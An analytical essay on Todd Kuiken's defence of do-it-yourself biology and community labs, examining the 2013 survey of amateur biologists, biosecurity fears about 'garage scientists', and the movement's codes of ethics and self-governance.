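# Todd Kuiken on do-it-yourself biology and community laboratories

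## Amateur biology and the fears it raised

Do-it-yourself biology (DIYbio) is the practice of experimental biology outside universities, companies and government laboratories. Some participants are amateurs who last studied biology at school, while others are trained scientists working in their own time. The movement took shape in the United States between 2005 and 2010 and had groups in several European countries by 2011. Its participants extract DNA from fruit, put genes into harmless bacteria, build cheap versions of laboratory machines and teach classes to their neighbours. Almost from the start, the movement worried some biosecurity specialists and journalists, who thought somebody in a garage might one day make a dangerous virus, by accident or on purpose.

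Todd Kuiken, an American science-policy researcher, spent much of the following decade arguing that this fear was misplaced. He said amateurs could not do what the headlines described, had taken up safety early, and governed themselves in ways professional scientists could learn from. He was also a partner of the community he studied.

### From the garage to the shared laboratory

People predicted amateur genetics before many practised it. Around 2000, when the Human Genome Project completed a working draft of the human genome, press articles forecast that hobbyists would soon explore DNA the way amateur astronomers explore the sky. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) describe these forecasts in *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, which reports the first survey of the movement.

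In 2005 Rob Carlson described in Wired magazine a laboratory he had built in his garage with equipment bought online. Carlson was hardly an amateur, having worked closely with the first synthetic biologists. In *Life Hackers*, a feature for Nature, Ledford (2010) traced the garage project to a method Carlson had developed with earlier colleagues for measuring tiny amounts of protein in single cells. The method used molecules they called tadpoles, which had a protein head that attached to the target protein and a DNA tail that could be counted after a standard reaction had copied it many times. The original version was too expensive to sell. Carlson reasoned that if he could get a simple version to work in a garage, it might also work in the field or in a doctor's office.

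The organised movement came three years later. By the account in *About DIYbio.org*, the organisation's own history, roughly 25 people met on 24 May 2008 in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio.org out of that meeting. Bobe worked for the Harvard bioengineer George Church. Cowell worked for iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, a yearly contest in which student teams design and build altered organisms. Cowell opened the evening by asking whether the group could become biology's Homebrew Computer Club, the 1970s hobbyists' club in California from which Apple emerged. The audience included a dozen graduate students, several software engineers, a few Harvard and MIT professors, and a teenager who had come with his father. (Grushkin and colleagues put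 the launch of the website at about the time of Carlson's article, which is three years too early.)

These groups started modestly, meeting in bars and extracting DNA from strawberries. Even so, people who wanted to experiment at home could meet with suspicion. The Tech's *As Synthetic Biology Becomes Affordable, Amateur Labs Thrive* (2008) describes a basement experimenter named Deeb, who could not see why he needed permits to tinker or why anyone thought his hobby more dangerous than a propane grill.

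The recession of 2008 helped the movement. It left skilled people and recent graduates with time and grievances, and shrinking biotechnology companies sold used equipment on eBay at prices individuals could afford. The cost of reading and writing DNA was also falling. Within about two years, according to Grushkin and colleagues, people who had been working in kitchens and garages were pooling money to rent commercial space. They created community labs, which are open to the public and funded by memberships, classes and donations. Genspace in Brooklyn, the first in the United States, opened in December 2010, and another followed in Sunnyvale, California. By 2013, a course of 9 to 12 hours at such a lab cost $150 to $300, and membership cost about $85 to $100 a month. Other amateurs worked in hackerspaces, shared workshops that are used mostly for building electronics and writing software but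 sometimes have a small biology bench.

Shared laboratories also helped with a practical problem. In April 2009 iGEM excluded amateur teams, citing liability and the lack of any safety framework for people working outside institutions. DIYbio.org responded by organising a safety working group. Two years later Genspace was providing bench space, equipment and advice to an iGEM team of students from Cooper Union and Columbia University.

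### Safety, security and the laboratory levels

Much of the argument about DIYbio depends on a few technical terms. Synthetic biology uses an engineering approach to design and build new genetic functions in living things. An iGEM team, for instance, receives a kit of more than a thousand standard DNA parts and assembles some of them into a system that makes a cell do something new. Many DIYbio activities are not synthetic biology. Extracting DNA from a strawberry, for example, does not change its genes.

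Biosafety means preventing accidental harm, and biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress set up to study terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, made much the same distinction in *Biological Proliferation and Terrorism* (2008). It described biosafety as keeping laboratory workers from infecting themselves and dangerous microbes from getting out, and biosecurity as keeping people from stealing or diverting those microbes. For example, sterilising a dish of bacteria with bleach before throwing it away is a biosafety measure, while asking a stranger what he intends to do before giving him a key to the laboratory is a biosecurity measure.

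US laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level. Biosafety Level 1 (BSL-1) covers organisms that are not known to cause disease in healthy adults and may be handled on an open bench. Popular beginners' kits use BSL-1 bacteria that glow after the user inserts a gene. Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2) covers moderate hazards and requires stricter precautions. Human cell lines are a common example. They cause no disease themselves, but human pathogens can infect them. The highest level, BSL-4, covers agents such as Ebola virus. Community labs generally kept to BSL-1, and the 2013 survey found few amateurs working above it.

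### Who was afraid, and of what

In December 2008, about six months after the meeting in the Cambridge pub, the congressional commission delivered its full report. *World at Risk* (2008) opens with the forecast that, unless the world acted urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one, and in January 2010 the commission (2010) repeated the warning to President Obama. Grushkin and colleagues later shortened it to a prediction that the United States would suffer a bioterrorist attack by 2013, but the original covered the whole world and more than one kind of weapon. The original forecast was also contentious, and the Arms Control Association reported that Henry Sokolski, one of the commission's members, had criticised it.

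The commission worried more about trained biologists than about hobbyists, because its members saw skill as the great obstacle to biological attack. They pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had ample money and access to scientific expertise but failed in its attempt to cause mass casualties with a biological agent. They concluded that the country should worry less about terrorists learning biology than about biologists turning to terrorism. The Justice Department had just named Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher, as the suspect it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Much of the commission's advice for the United States therefore concerned professional laboratories, including some 400 facilities authorised to hold the most dangerous agents and the nearly 15,000 people approved to work with them.

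This reasoning only partly supports Kuiken's case. If lack of skill is what keeps a malicious person from making a weapon, a beginner putting a glow gene into bacteria is far from being a threat. Yet the commissioners chose as their epigraph a remark by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy: "Only a thin wall of terrorist ignorance and inexperience now protects us." DIYbio exists to reduce ignorance and inexperience of biology. At a symposium in Los Angeles in January 2010, the biologist Roger Brent estimated that about 300 people had manipulated DNA by 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference on the risks of the new genetic techniques, and more than 350,000 by 2010. By those figures, most of the spread had nothing to do with hobbyists, who were only beginning to organise.

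Official opinion in 2010 was fairly relaxed. That September, Bobe testified before the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which later called DIYbio's collaborations "commendable". The commission recommended "prudent vigilance" as synthetic biology advanced, but no new regulation.

A dispute over bird flu research changed the mood. Two professional research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread among mammals, and had submitted their results to Nature and Science. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked them to leave out details. Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma* (2012) describes the front-page coverage that followed. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization favoured publication. *Fears that amateurs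 might make deadly virus* (Zimmer, 2012) reports that in March the US advisers supported publishing revised versions. One of the disputed papers had been published by 21 June, the date of PBS's *Carl Zimmer Uncovers Our 'Planet of Viruses'* (2012).

Amateurs entered the dispute as possible readers of the papers. At a meeting of biosecurity experts in Washington in late February, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, a member of the advisory board, said, "I worry about the garage scientist, about the do-your-own scientist." He meant someone who only wanted to see whether it could be done. Zimmer (2012) reported the remark in the New York Times and asked another board member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, about it. Casadevall agreed and added that "humans are very inventive". Their fear was more about biosafety than biosecurity, since the person they had in mind meant no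 harm but might let something escape. Only evidence about hobbyists' abilities and precautions can address that fear, because people with good intentions can still have accidents.

The replies that Zimmer collected mainly addressed whether amateurs were able to make viruses. Kuiken said that typical projects were simple, such as making bacteria glow, and that producing viruses took much more expensive equipment: "It's not going to happen in someone's basement." Ellen Jorgensen, the president of Genspace, compared the would-be virus maker to someone who hopes to become a four-star chef by reading about it, without a teacher. Bobe complained that people overestimated the amateurs' technology and underestimated their ethics, though he also thought that there "ought to be oversight down the road". All three had a stake in the movement, but Jorgensen had worked with viruses for her doctorate,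 and her point about training agrees with what the 2008 commission had concluded about the difficulty of biological weapons.

Kuiken was angrier in *What's the Risk Associated with Citizen Scientists?*, an opinion piece he wrote in answer to the Times article. He wrote that the risk from amateurs was "little to none" and that the experts were using them as a scapegoat. The US National Institutes of Health had listed the bird flu grant in a public database since April 2010, along with similar studies by the same researchers going back to 2007. He asked why nobody had raised the alarm then. This is hard to answer as a criticism of how the government reviewed its own grants, but it has less force against Osterholm, because a late worry may still be sound.

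In *DIYbio*, an article for The Scientist in March 2013, Kuiken listed three headlines about amateur biology from the preceding year and judged much of the alarm "overblown". The first, "Amateurs Are New Fear in Creating Mutant Virus", was the title of Zimmer's Times article, which is much calmer than its headline and gives the sceptics ample room. Another Times headline, about DIY biology "on the Wings of the Mockingjay", alludes to a genetically altered bird in the Hunger Games novels. The third, "Hacking the President's DNA", comes from an Atlantic article that describes an imagined plot in 2016, in which anonymous biohackers release a virus that passes harmlessly from person to person until it reaches the US president. The press used the word "biohacker" both for highly skilled people committing deliberate murder, as in that scenario, and for Osterholm's careless tinkerer.

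Kuiken continued to collect such headlines. *Biology Without Borders* (Kuiken, 2020) quotes a 2009 Wall Street Journal headline about biohackers who "Discover Their Inner Frankenstein". His 2016 commentary for Nature, republished in Scientific American as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*, mocks a newspaper for announcing that a gene-editing kit let people "play God at the kitchen table".

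### Kuiken's place in the movement

Kuiken came to the subject from environmental science. For his doctorate at Tennessee Tech University, he studied how mercury moves between forests and the air, and according to Bio Summit's *Todd Kuiken*, he had also worked on a mercury pollution campaign at the National Wildlife Federation. He then spent eight years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy institute in Washington, where he led the Synthetic Biology Project. The center had set up the project in August 2008 with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science.

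In 2010 the project partnered with DIYbio.org, again with Sloan money. The stated aim was to keep a fast-growing community safe while encouraging it to grow. In Bionity's *Responsible science for do-it-yourself biologists*, David Rejeski, the project's director, spoke of growing "a safety culture from within". The collaboration produced codes of ethics and a service for asking biosafety professionals questions.

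In a November post on DIYbio.org's website, *DIYbio and the "MAN"*, Kuiken (2010) urged the group's members to take the concerns of government agencies seriously, "as I think we are doing", and to turn those concerns into excitement. The post also retells the story of a Detroit teenager whose home-made nuclear experiments ended with the Environmental Protection Agency tearing down his laboratory. Kuiken took the story as a warning about both real danger and official overreaction.

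He later spent five years at the Genetic Engineering and Society Center at North Carolina State University. The center's *Todd Kuiken* lists a 2017 grant of $706,750 from the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, held in partnership with Genspace, to study biosafety and biosecurity in DIYbio. He then became a science and technology analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which provides non-partisan research to Congress. He wrote reports there on synthetic biology in 2022 and on artificial intelligence in the biological sciences in 2023.

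Kuiken had met the people in the movement and knew its laboratories, so he knew things its critics did not. His closeness to them also gave him an interest in their reputation. The same is true of Daniel Grushkin, a founder of Genspace and first author of the 2013 survey report.

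## The 2013 survey and its seven myths

Until 2013 Kuiken based his case mostly on what he had seen in the laboratories and heard from the people who ran them. That November he published a report with Grushkin and Piers Millet that backed it with survey data. Millet was deputy head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. The report labels seven common beliefs about amateur biologists as myths and answers each with a "reality", in most cases a survey result.

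### Who answered

Grushkin wrote the 26 questions, with advice from Kuiken and from Bobe of DIYbio.org. The survey ran online from January to March 2013. Grushkin recruited respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, the forums of hackerspaces and community labs, and the movement's leaders, and 359 people replied. That was roughly a tenth of the whole community, which the authors estimated at 3,000 to 4,000 people from message board subscriptions and the labs' own estimates. About 82% of respondents lived in the United States, 10% in Europe and 4% in Canada. Nearly half had a master's degree or a doctorate, though the authors counted medical and law degrees as doctorates. Only 305 people answered the question about workplaces and 210 the one about organisms, and the percentages use those smaller totals.

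The survey invitation was not neutral. Grushkin (2013), in *DIYbio.org survey, win a free iPad/OpenPRC*, told forum members that a series of articles had portrayed them as national security risks and that he wanted to dispel the misconceptions. Two hours later he added that the survey was "our opportunity to show the world what we're about". Anyone who read this knew which answers would help, and people with alarming projects had a good reason not to respond. In the same thread, Bobe hoped the sample would be as representative as possible and thought members of local groups were the key to achieving this. But recruiting through groups mostly reaches people who already belong to them, which matters for the report's most quoted figure.

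The Wilson Center advertised the survey as the first ever, but DIYbio.org's *Survey* describes an earlier one that also covered safety and regulation. The organisation ran it from 20 April to 7 May, and the data file names that Bishop (2013) lists in *DIY Community Member Survey For Upcoming Exhibition* place it in 2010. Its organisers warned that columns in the data were misaligned and asked people not to use the results formally. On the DIYbio forum, McCorkle and kyb3R (2012) discuss another attempt, which attracted only 17 respondents, compared with the Wilson Center's 359. Its organiser considered that too few to analyse.

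### Where they worked

The first myth on the list was that amateurs work anonymously and alone. Only 23 respondents, or 8%, worked exclusively at home, and the authors concluded that the other 92% worked "in group spaces".

That 92% is what remains after subtracting the 8%. The report's wording includes conventional academic, corporate and government laboratories in that figure, as well as community labs and hackerspaces. It is hard to tell how many people used only conventional laboratories, because the published breakdown contains an error. It lists 150 people as working in a single place, but the figures for each place add up to 119: 1 in an institutional laboratory, 37 in a hackerspace, 58 in a community lab and 23 at home.

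If the 1 should have been 32, the total comes to 150. The change also brings the number of people who did any work in an institutional laboratory to 86, which is 28% of 305, the share the authors give elsewhere. With the printed figure it would be 55 people, or 18%. The other counts already match their published percentages:

| Where respondents worked | People | Share of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Community lab | 140 | 46% |
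| Hackerspace | 108 | 35% |
| Academic, corporate or government laboratory | 86 (reconstructed) | 28% |
| Home | 79 | 26% |
| Home only | 23 | 8% |
| More than one place | 117 | 38% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people could name several places. The correction is a reconstruction from the printed figures. The proper test would be to compare it with the raw responses, which the Wilson Center's *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* page links to.

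On this reading, 199 of the 282 people behind the "92%" used a community lab or a hackerspace at least part of the time. Another 32 worked only in institutional laboratories, and 13 divided their time between an institution and home. The remaining 38 answered the question but do not appear in the breakdown. So about 65% of respondents, not 92%, can be shown to have worked in the shared amateur spaces that the argument is about.

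This is still a clear majority, and the people who worked at home were less isolated than the stereotype suggests. Of the 79 who did some of their work at home, 56 also worked somewhere else, 43 of them in a community lab or hackerspace. A government agency could probably reach most of them through a group, as the authors argued. It is less clear that the group would notice a dangerous experiment done at home, since its other members do not see the work done there.

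### What they could do

Osterholm's fear of the garage scientist matches the second myth, that amateurs could unleash a deadly epidemic. The survey is most useful on this point. In the previous two years, 13% of respondents had synthesised a gene, which the survey report calls a first step in bioengineering, and 45% had added a gene to bacteria. The report compares this to a community of computer users in which few had ever written a program and fewer than half had installed one. Grushkin explained in Vice's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* that even adding a gene can take little more than a kit ordered online.

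Twelve of the 210 people who answered the question about organisms had worked with BSL-2 material. Most of this work involved human cell lines, and some involved mice. One respondent claimed to work with pit vipers, and another on a system for detecting influenza. The responses did not show what these people had done, or where. Some of it may have been ordinary professional work, given how many respondents also used institutional laboratories.

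These figures describe the typical amateur well, but Osterholm was worried about the exceptional one. *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) cites figures from the 2013 survey showing that about 15% of respondents had studied biology at doctoral level. We can learn little about them from the average member's experience with glow kits. The authors argued that making a new pathogen would take the skills of a seasoned virologist and access to pathogens. Most biology doctorates provide neither. But this argument concerns the difficulty of the task, and it would hold whatever the survey had found. The authors also thought it "almost certain" that the community would become more skilled.

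The authors relied mostly on examples to answer the opposite charge, that amateurs are too incompetent to contribute anything. About 40% of respondents had built some of their own equipment. The best-known product was OpenPCR, a $600 kit for a machine that copies DNA, when professional versions cost more than $2,000. Three Dutch amateurs had won $52,000 in a design competition for a handheld malaria test and started a company, Amplino. The authors also cited Foldit, an online game whose players worked out the shape of an HIV enzyme in three weeks, after scientists had failed to do so for a decade. Foldit is a weaker example, because protein engineers designed the game and the players did no laboratory work. In summary, the authors claimed only that amateurs were best at finding new uses and cheaper methods for things that laboratories could already do.

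### Oversight and openness

"Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology" also lists as a myth that amateurs are averse to government oversight. In the survey, 75% of respondents wanted no additional oversight at present, and 57% wanted none in the future either, which most people would call aversion. The answers do contradict the idea that amateurs oppose regulation uniformly and on principle, since 43% accepted that it should come at some point. Some of the 43% thought amateurs should face the same rules as universities and companies. Others wanted the government to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people and laboratories, or to wait until the technology reached a certain level, such as when somebody could synthesise the poliovirus genome at home, as one respondent suggested.

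In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a geneticist at Stony Brook University, rebuilt poliovirus from gene sequences he had ordered online. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have since screened orders for dangerous sequences, and in 2013 amateurs still depended on those companies for genes.

The authors answered the charge that amateurs lack the understanding to act ethically with a survey question about openness. On a scale from 1 (completely private) to 5 (completely transparent), 73% of respondents placed themselves at 4 or 5, and 6% preferred privacy. The authors described the 73% as "almost all", which overstates the result. Openness is not the same as ethics, but it helps, because other people can object to a project only if they know about it. The authors also cited the codes of ethics that American and European groups had drafted in 2011, and community labs' rules against animal experiments, which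 avoid many of the harder ethical questions.

### Spills, seeds and infiltrators

The sixth belief was that amateurs risk accidents and the release of engineered organisms. The authors judged the present risk low because so few people were doing sophisticated genetic work. Community labs paid waste disposal firms, and many respondents who grew bacteria or yeast killed them with bleach before disposal. But eight of 212 respondents took their waste to university laboratories, perhaps without permission, and some of the 38% who worked in several places carried experiments between them and could spill something on the way. A spill of BSL-1 organisms would matter little, but the authors thought stricter transport rules might be necessary if amateur laboratories moved up to BSL-2.

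The report deserves credit for including one project that fits badly with this reassurance. In June 2013 a Californian team, made up of two scientists with doctorates and a business graduate, used Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, to collect nearly half a million dollars within a month. The team wanted to develop a glow-in-the-dark plant and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. They planned to insert the new genes with a gene gun, a device that shoots DNA into plant cells. Because of this method, the seeds escaped federal regulation, and backers could plant them anywhere in the United States.

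The group also planned to send out kits that let backers insert their own genes. The kits used Agrobacterium, a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants and that the US Department of Agriculture did regulate. Backers who received a kit might therefore need a federal permit, though those who received finished seeds would not. Few people outside agribusiness knew that the permit process existed. When the report appeared, nobody knew whether the plant would work or how the authorities would react if people grew it.

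Although an engineered glowing plant is not obviously dangerous, a single project by three people could have put one into thousands of gardens, and an average across the survey's 359 respondents would not have shown this. At a conference in Cambridge, England, that year, one delegate imagined thousands of people making "millions of invasive species".

The authors cited no survey figure against the last belief, that community labs might unknowingly shelter bioterrorists, and relied instead on how the labs operated. Directors vetted new members and projects and approved materials coming in and out, and many knew somebody at the FBI. Members worked in sight of one another. The labs also lacked containment equipment, so anyone who smuggled in a pathogen would endanger himself first and then the people working nearby. The authors conceded that these conditions might not stop a determined person,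 who could learn skills in a community lab and misuse them elsewhere, or trick other members into helping.

### What 359 answers cannot rule out

Suppose that 3 of 3,500 amateur biologists were dangerous. A perfectly random sample of 359 people would include about a tenth of the community, so each of the three would have roughly a 90% chance of escaping it. The chance that the sample would miss all three is

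(1 − 359/3,500)³ ≈ 0.72,

or 72%. For the question about organisms, with its 210 answers, the figure rises to 83%. There would have to be about 28 dangerous people in the community before a random sample of 359 had a 95% chance of including even one of them.

This also assumes random selection and honest answers, but the respondents had volunteered, knew what the survey was for, and described their own conduct. A survey like this can show what most amateurs do, which was worth knowing when newspapers were guessing, but it cannot rule out a rare bad or reckless actor.

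The authors knew this. They wrote that it was difficult to rule out risks with certainty because nobody could know what every member of such a decentralised movement was doing, and that they did not intend the results to be definitive. Their conclusion is firmer than these caveats allow. It opens with the claim that the DIYbio community "is not an anonymous threat to public biosafety and security".

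### Benchmarks and horizons

The most interesting of the report's six recommendations call for policymakers and amateurs to agree in advance on benchmarks that would show when government oversight should change. A benchmark might track the state of the technology, amateurs' access to it, or the number of people practising. The authors did not set a value for any of these. They came closest when they wrote that the arrival of cheap machines for printing long stretches of DNA "may be a watershed moment", since amateurs would no longer need the companies that screen DNA orders.

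They also asked policymakers to look no more than five to seven years ahead when discussing risk, to 2018 or 2020 at the latest, because speculation about distant capabilities created "fear instead of insight". The limit excludes less than it seems to, since The Atlantic's story about a virus tailored to the president is set in 2016. Their real objection to that story was therefore about skill, not dates. A short horizon also has a drawback, because governments can take years to write rules. Benchmarks would reduce this problem by settling beforehand what should trigger action, which is a good reason to adopt both recommendations or neither.

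The other four recommendations were friendlier to the movement. The authors asked institutions to support its teaching, which made sense because 41% of respondents described their projects as educational, more than chose any other category. Genspace, for example, had trained and mentored nearly 50 students for a New York school competition in identifying species by their DNA. The authors also urged universities and companies to form partnerships with amateurs, and governments to meet amateurs more often. Finally, they wanted governments to support community labs with grants, surplus equipment and safety training. Paris had already given a community lab called La Paillasse public money and 900 square feet of free space. The case for funding is reasonable, but the first author had co-founded a community lab.

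### How people received it

Kuiken, posting as "todd", announced the report on the DIYbio forum on 19 November 2013 in a post titled *New Report* (2013). The Wilson Center's press release, *First-ever survey of Do-It-Yourself Biology community challenges myths* (2013), repeated the 92% and added that the number of amateurs had "almost doubled in the last year". The report states only that a third of active participants had joined in the second half of 2012. Vice reported that more than half had started within a year, which may be the source of the doubling claim. But a survey of current members misses everyone who has left, so a large share of newcomers can mean high turnover as easily as growth.

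Coverage was mostly sympathetic. Vice pointed out that Grushkin had "some skin in the game", and said it could be time to worry once the average amateur could write whole genomes. In the trade press, SynBioBeta's *Friendly, Open, Innovative* mocked the idea that amateurs could set off the apocalypse by kicking a flask. In November 2016 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, was still citing the survey as reassurance that most amateurs used harmless organisms and worked in groups.

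The sharpest exchange was about money. Nature's editors responded to the report with an editorial called "The DIY dilemma". They agreed that misconceptions could cause society to miss opportunities, but they doubted the relevance of amateur science and wanted tighter government supervision. In *DIY scientists should not trade creativity for funding*, a reply published in The Conversation, Henry (2013) argued against accepting more control in return for government money. He thought the money was unlikely to bring stability at a time of budget cuts, and that control beyond what law and ethics required would destroy the movement's best quality, its "spontaneous creativity". He preferred a mixture of funders with different aims. His objection also applies to the report, which called for public grants without saying much about what governments might want in return.

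Henry also wrote that almost a third of the hobbyists held full-time research posts, but the report does not support this. It gives 28% as the share who did some or all of their amateur work in an institutional laboratory, and people can use one without being employed there.

The general public had little opinion of amateur biologists because it had not heard of them. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013), commissioned by the Wilson Center, surveyed 804 American adults by telephone in January 2013. About 92% knew nothing of the DIYbio movement, and 7% had heard of it. The headlines had not created a public panic, whatever other harm they had done. The people who held the fear Kuiken was fighting were mainly experts, officials and journalists.

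The poll also gave some reason to doubt that education alone would win people over. At first, 15% of respondents thought the risks of synthetic biology would outweigh its benefits, and 18% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. After interviewers read out a short description of the risks and benefits, those shares rose to 33% and 24%. The shift is not surprising, since the description mentioned weapons and environmental harm. Respondents divided almost evenly on regulation, with 45% favouring federal rules for synthetic biology research and 43% favouring voluntary guidelines. Only a third had much confidence in the federal government to manage the risks of new technology, while 69% had that confidence in university scientists.

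### The survey of 2021

Nobody repeated the exercise on a similar scale until 2021, when Anna Verena Eireiner, a sociologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a 28-question survey from March to November and obtained 152 usable responses. Her survey had some of the same weaknesses as the 2013 one. In *DIY Bio Community Survey 2021*, Eireiner (2021) offered gift cards as prizes and told forum members that the study would help to address "sensationalism and negative portrayals". Her sample was also a smaller share of a movement that had grown. In *Envisioning grassroots science*, Eireiner (2025) reports that the DIYbio forum alone had more than 5,100 members by 2022 and cautions that the survey does not fully represent them.

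The respondents were, if anything, less amateur than those of 2013. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner 2025) reports that about 92% had at least some college education, and 76% had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. More than half had worked in academia at some time, and 21% still did. Eireiner therefore argues that "citizen science" is the wrong label for much of DIYbio, which is closer to professional science done in a different place. This training makes the movement look more competent, and so probably safer in its habits, but it also weakens any reassurance that amateurs know too little to do harm.

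The largest change was in where people worked. Of the 107 people who answered that question, 50% used a private laboratory at home, compared with the 26% who had done any work at home in the 2013 survey. With 107 answers, chance could move a figure by about ten percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain a 24-point rise. The share using an independent community lab rose less, from 46% to 53%. The pandemic is one likely cause of the shift, since it closed shared spaces such as the public library where an Ottawa group had set up its equipment. Eireiner also recruited through social media and email lists, and may have reached more people without a local laboratory than Grushkin did. The count may still have missed some home workers, because Eireiner found that a number of British and German amateurs avoided talking about home experiments, while Canadians mentioned theirs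 casually.

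## Kuiken's case for self-governance

Kuiken argued for self-governance by amateur biologists in a 2013 article for The Scientist, a March 2016 commentary in Nature and his 2020 book chapter, "Biology Without Borders". The survey could only partly support his argument, because it recorded what amateurs were doing in 2013, and his argument also concerns what will restrain them once they can do more.

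### The argument

In The Scientist, Kuiken wrote that critics overestimated amateurs' abilities and underestimated their ethics. As amateurs gain skill, this argument depends increasingly on their ethics. As evidence of those ethics, he cited the safety measures amateurs had set up without waiting for a regulator.

By 2016, CRISPR–Cas9 was testing both claims. The new technique lets a user cut DNA at a chosen place and change the gene there, and journalists had begun to worry about amateurs using it. In the Nature commentary, which Scientific American republished, Kuiken accepted that the materials were easy to get. High-school students and community labs had received them in the 2015 iGEM starting kits. But he found few amateurs using the technique. The heads of Genspace and of Baltimore Under Ground Science Space (BUGSS), another community lab, said their users were interested, but no current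 project at either lab required it. Most amateurs wanted to build genetic circuits in bacteria or yeast, and older methods were good enough for that.

Kuiken also wrote that amateurs lacked the knowledge to make edits that had the desired effect. His examples do not prove this, because people who have no use for a tool may still be able to learn it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a paper on myths about the field, supports the claim better. It argues that amateurs struggle with even rudimentary experiments because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. It adds that the members who do more sophisticated work tend to be trained biologists, so the argument does not apply to them.

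His claim that amateurs were ahead of the professionals rests on timing. Amateurs wrote codes of conduct in 2011, when the movement had, by his count, a single shared laboratory. Professional scientists did much of their arguing about the bird flu experiments while journals were already reviewing the papers. The US National Academy of Sciences, he wrote, began to discuss the risks of gene drives seriously only after researchers had published a demonstration in fruit flies in 2015. (A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread quickly through a wild population.)

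Both criticisms are fair, but it is easier to act early when there is little dangerous work to govern. Professionals have sometimes acted early too. The Asilomar conference took place before genetic engineering had spread, and the National Institutes of Health then issued guidelines that Genspace's advisers later helped the lab follow.

Kuiken conceded that community norms would have little effect on someone intent on harm, but argued that such a person could just as easily work in a government, university or company laboratory. The case of Bruce Ivins, a government scientist suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, supports this point. His case is a good reason to watch professionals, but it does not make amateurs any safer. Kuiken also thought that open, collaborative labs would reduce, "if not eliminate", the danger of mutant organisms escaping from basements. This argument applies much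 less to people working in actual basements than to those in shared labs.

He concluded from this that everyone, not just amateurs, needed more decentralised governance. He wanted codes of conduct for funding agencies, regulators, researchers inside and outside institutions, directors of community labs, and developers of crowdfunding platforms. Including crowdfunding is the most original part, because a platform can refuse money to a project that no lab director will ever see. The strongest version of his argument is that no single authority can reach everyone who can alter genes, so those who provide bench space, money and materials have to set conditions.

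In "Biology Without Borders", Kuiken called this collective governance. He based it on the principles that the community has to consent to the rules and that the rules have to change as quickly as the technology does. He offered two possible reasons why no regulator had imposed rules on amateurs: the authorities had recognised their responsible conduct, or could not realistically govern such a scattered, multinational group.

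### The codes of 2011

Kuiken and Bobe convened the meetings that produced the codes of ethics. DIYbio.org's *Codes* describes a congress at the London School of Economics in May 2011, with participants from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland, and another in San Francisco in July, with people from six American groups. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's website (2011) carried an invitation for each active group to send one or two delegates for a single day.

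The European draft has ten principles and the American one has seven. Both call for openness, education and peaceful purposes, and both use the same words on safety: "Adopt safe practices." The American draft also praises tinkering, while the European one asks people to be modest ("Know you don't know everything") and to remain accountable for upholding the code.

That does not explain how to dispose of a culture, for example. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, still regard the codes as the first time the movement publicly and formally recognised biosafety as a guiding principle. They date the movement's first detailed public guidance to April 2020, nine years later. So amateurs agreed on values before their work grew, as Kuiken said, but most of the practical instructions came long afterwards. According to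 *Code of Ethics*, a page in DIYbio.org's online archive, nobody has formally revised either draft since 2011, although a community summit in 2018 added a statement of shared purpose.

Kuiken wrote that rules would work only if the community developed and agreed on them together. Informal notes on the website diyhpl.us (2011), under the heading "Todd & Jason, hijacking diybio", show that not everyone thought this had happened. They include the question of why meetings with a few groups should represent a community that existed mainly online, and a warning that DIYbio.org would split if a code from closed-door meetings became mandatory. The code never became mandatory, and Kuiken later wrote that he and his partners had never meant every member to adopt it. That answers the complaint, but a code that people may ignore restrains only those who already agree with it.

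### Advice for people who ask

Genspace recruited an outside advisory board in December 2011, a year after it opened. Its members came from universities, government and industry. They answered safety questions, reviewed whether certain projects were suitable for a BSL-1 lab, and helped keep hazardous chemicals to a minimum. According to Kuiken's 2020 account, when the lab's directors lacked the expertise to vet a project themselves, they turned to the advisers.

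Other labs had similar arrangements. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* reproduces the code of conduct at BioCurious, in Sunnyvale, which requires members to put every protocol through a safety group and to declare every reagent before it arrives. The code also bans injecting people and requires altered organisms to stay in the lab that made them. The safety committee can change or reject an experiment. The lab can enforce these rules because it controls the workspace and who enters it. Rules vary between labs, and at least one, in Berkeley, California, allows BSL-2 work.

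For people without such a committee, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center launched Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013. Anyone could submit a question online. A panel of volunteers, mostly university biosafety officers, met to discuss it and published an answer that others could look up. DIYbio.org's history of the service, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, lists Kuiken among the past contributors.

In *Nature* he described the panels as reviewing project proposals and flagging safety problems, which makes the service sound more like a review committee than it was. The closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, calls it an experimental educational service that took questions "from strangers on the internet". The experts often knew little about the questioner's workspace, which made it hard to give good advice. They could not find out whether anybody followed their advice, and careless people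 probably would not have asked for it.

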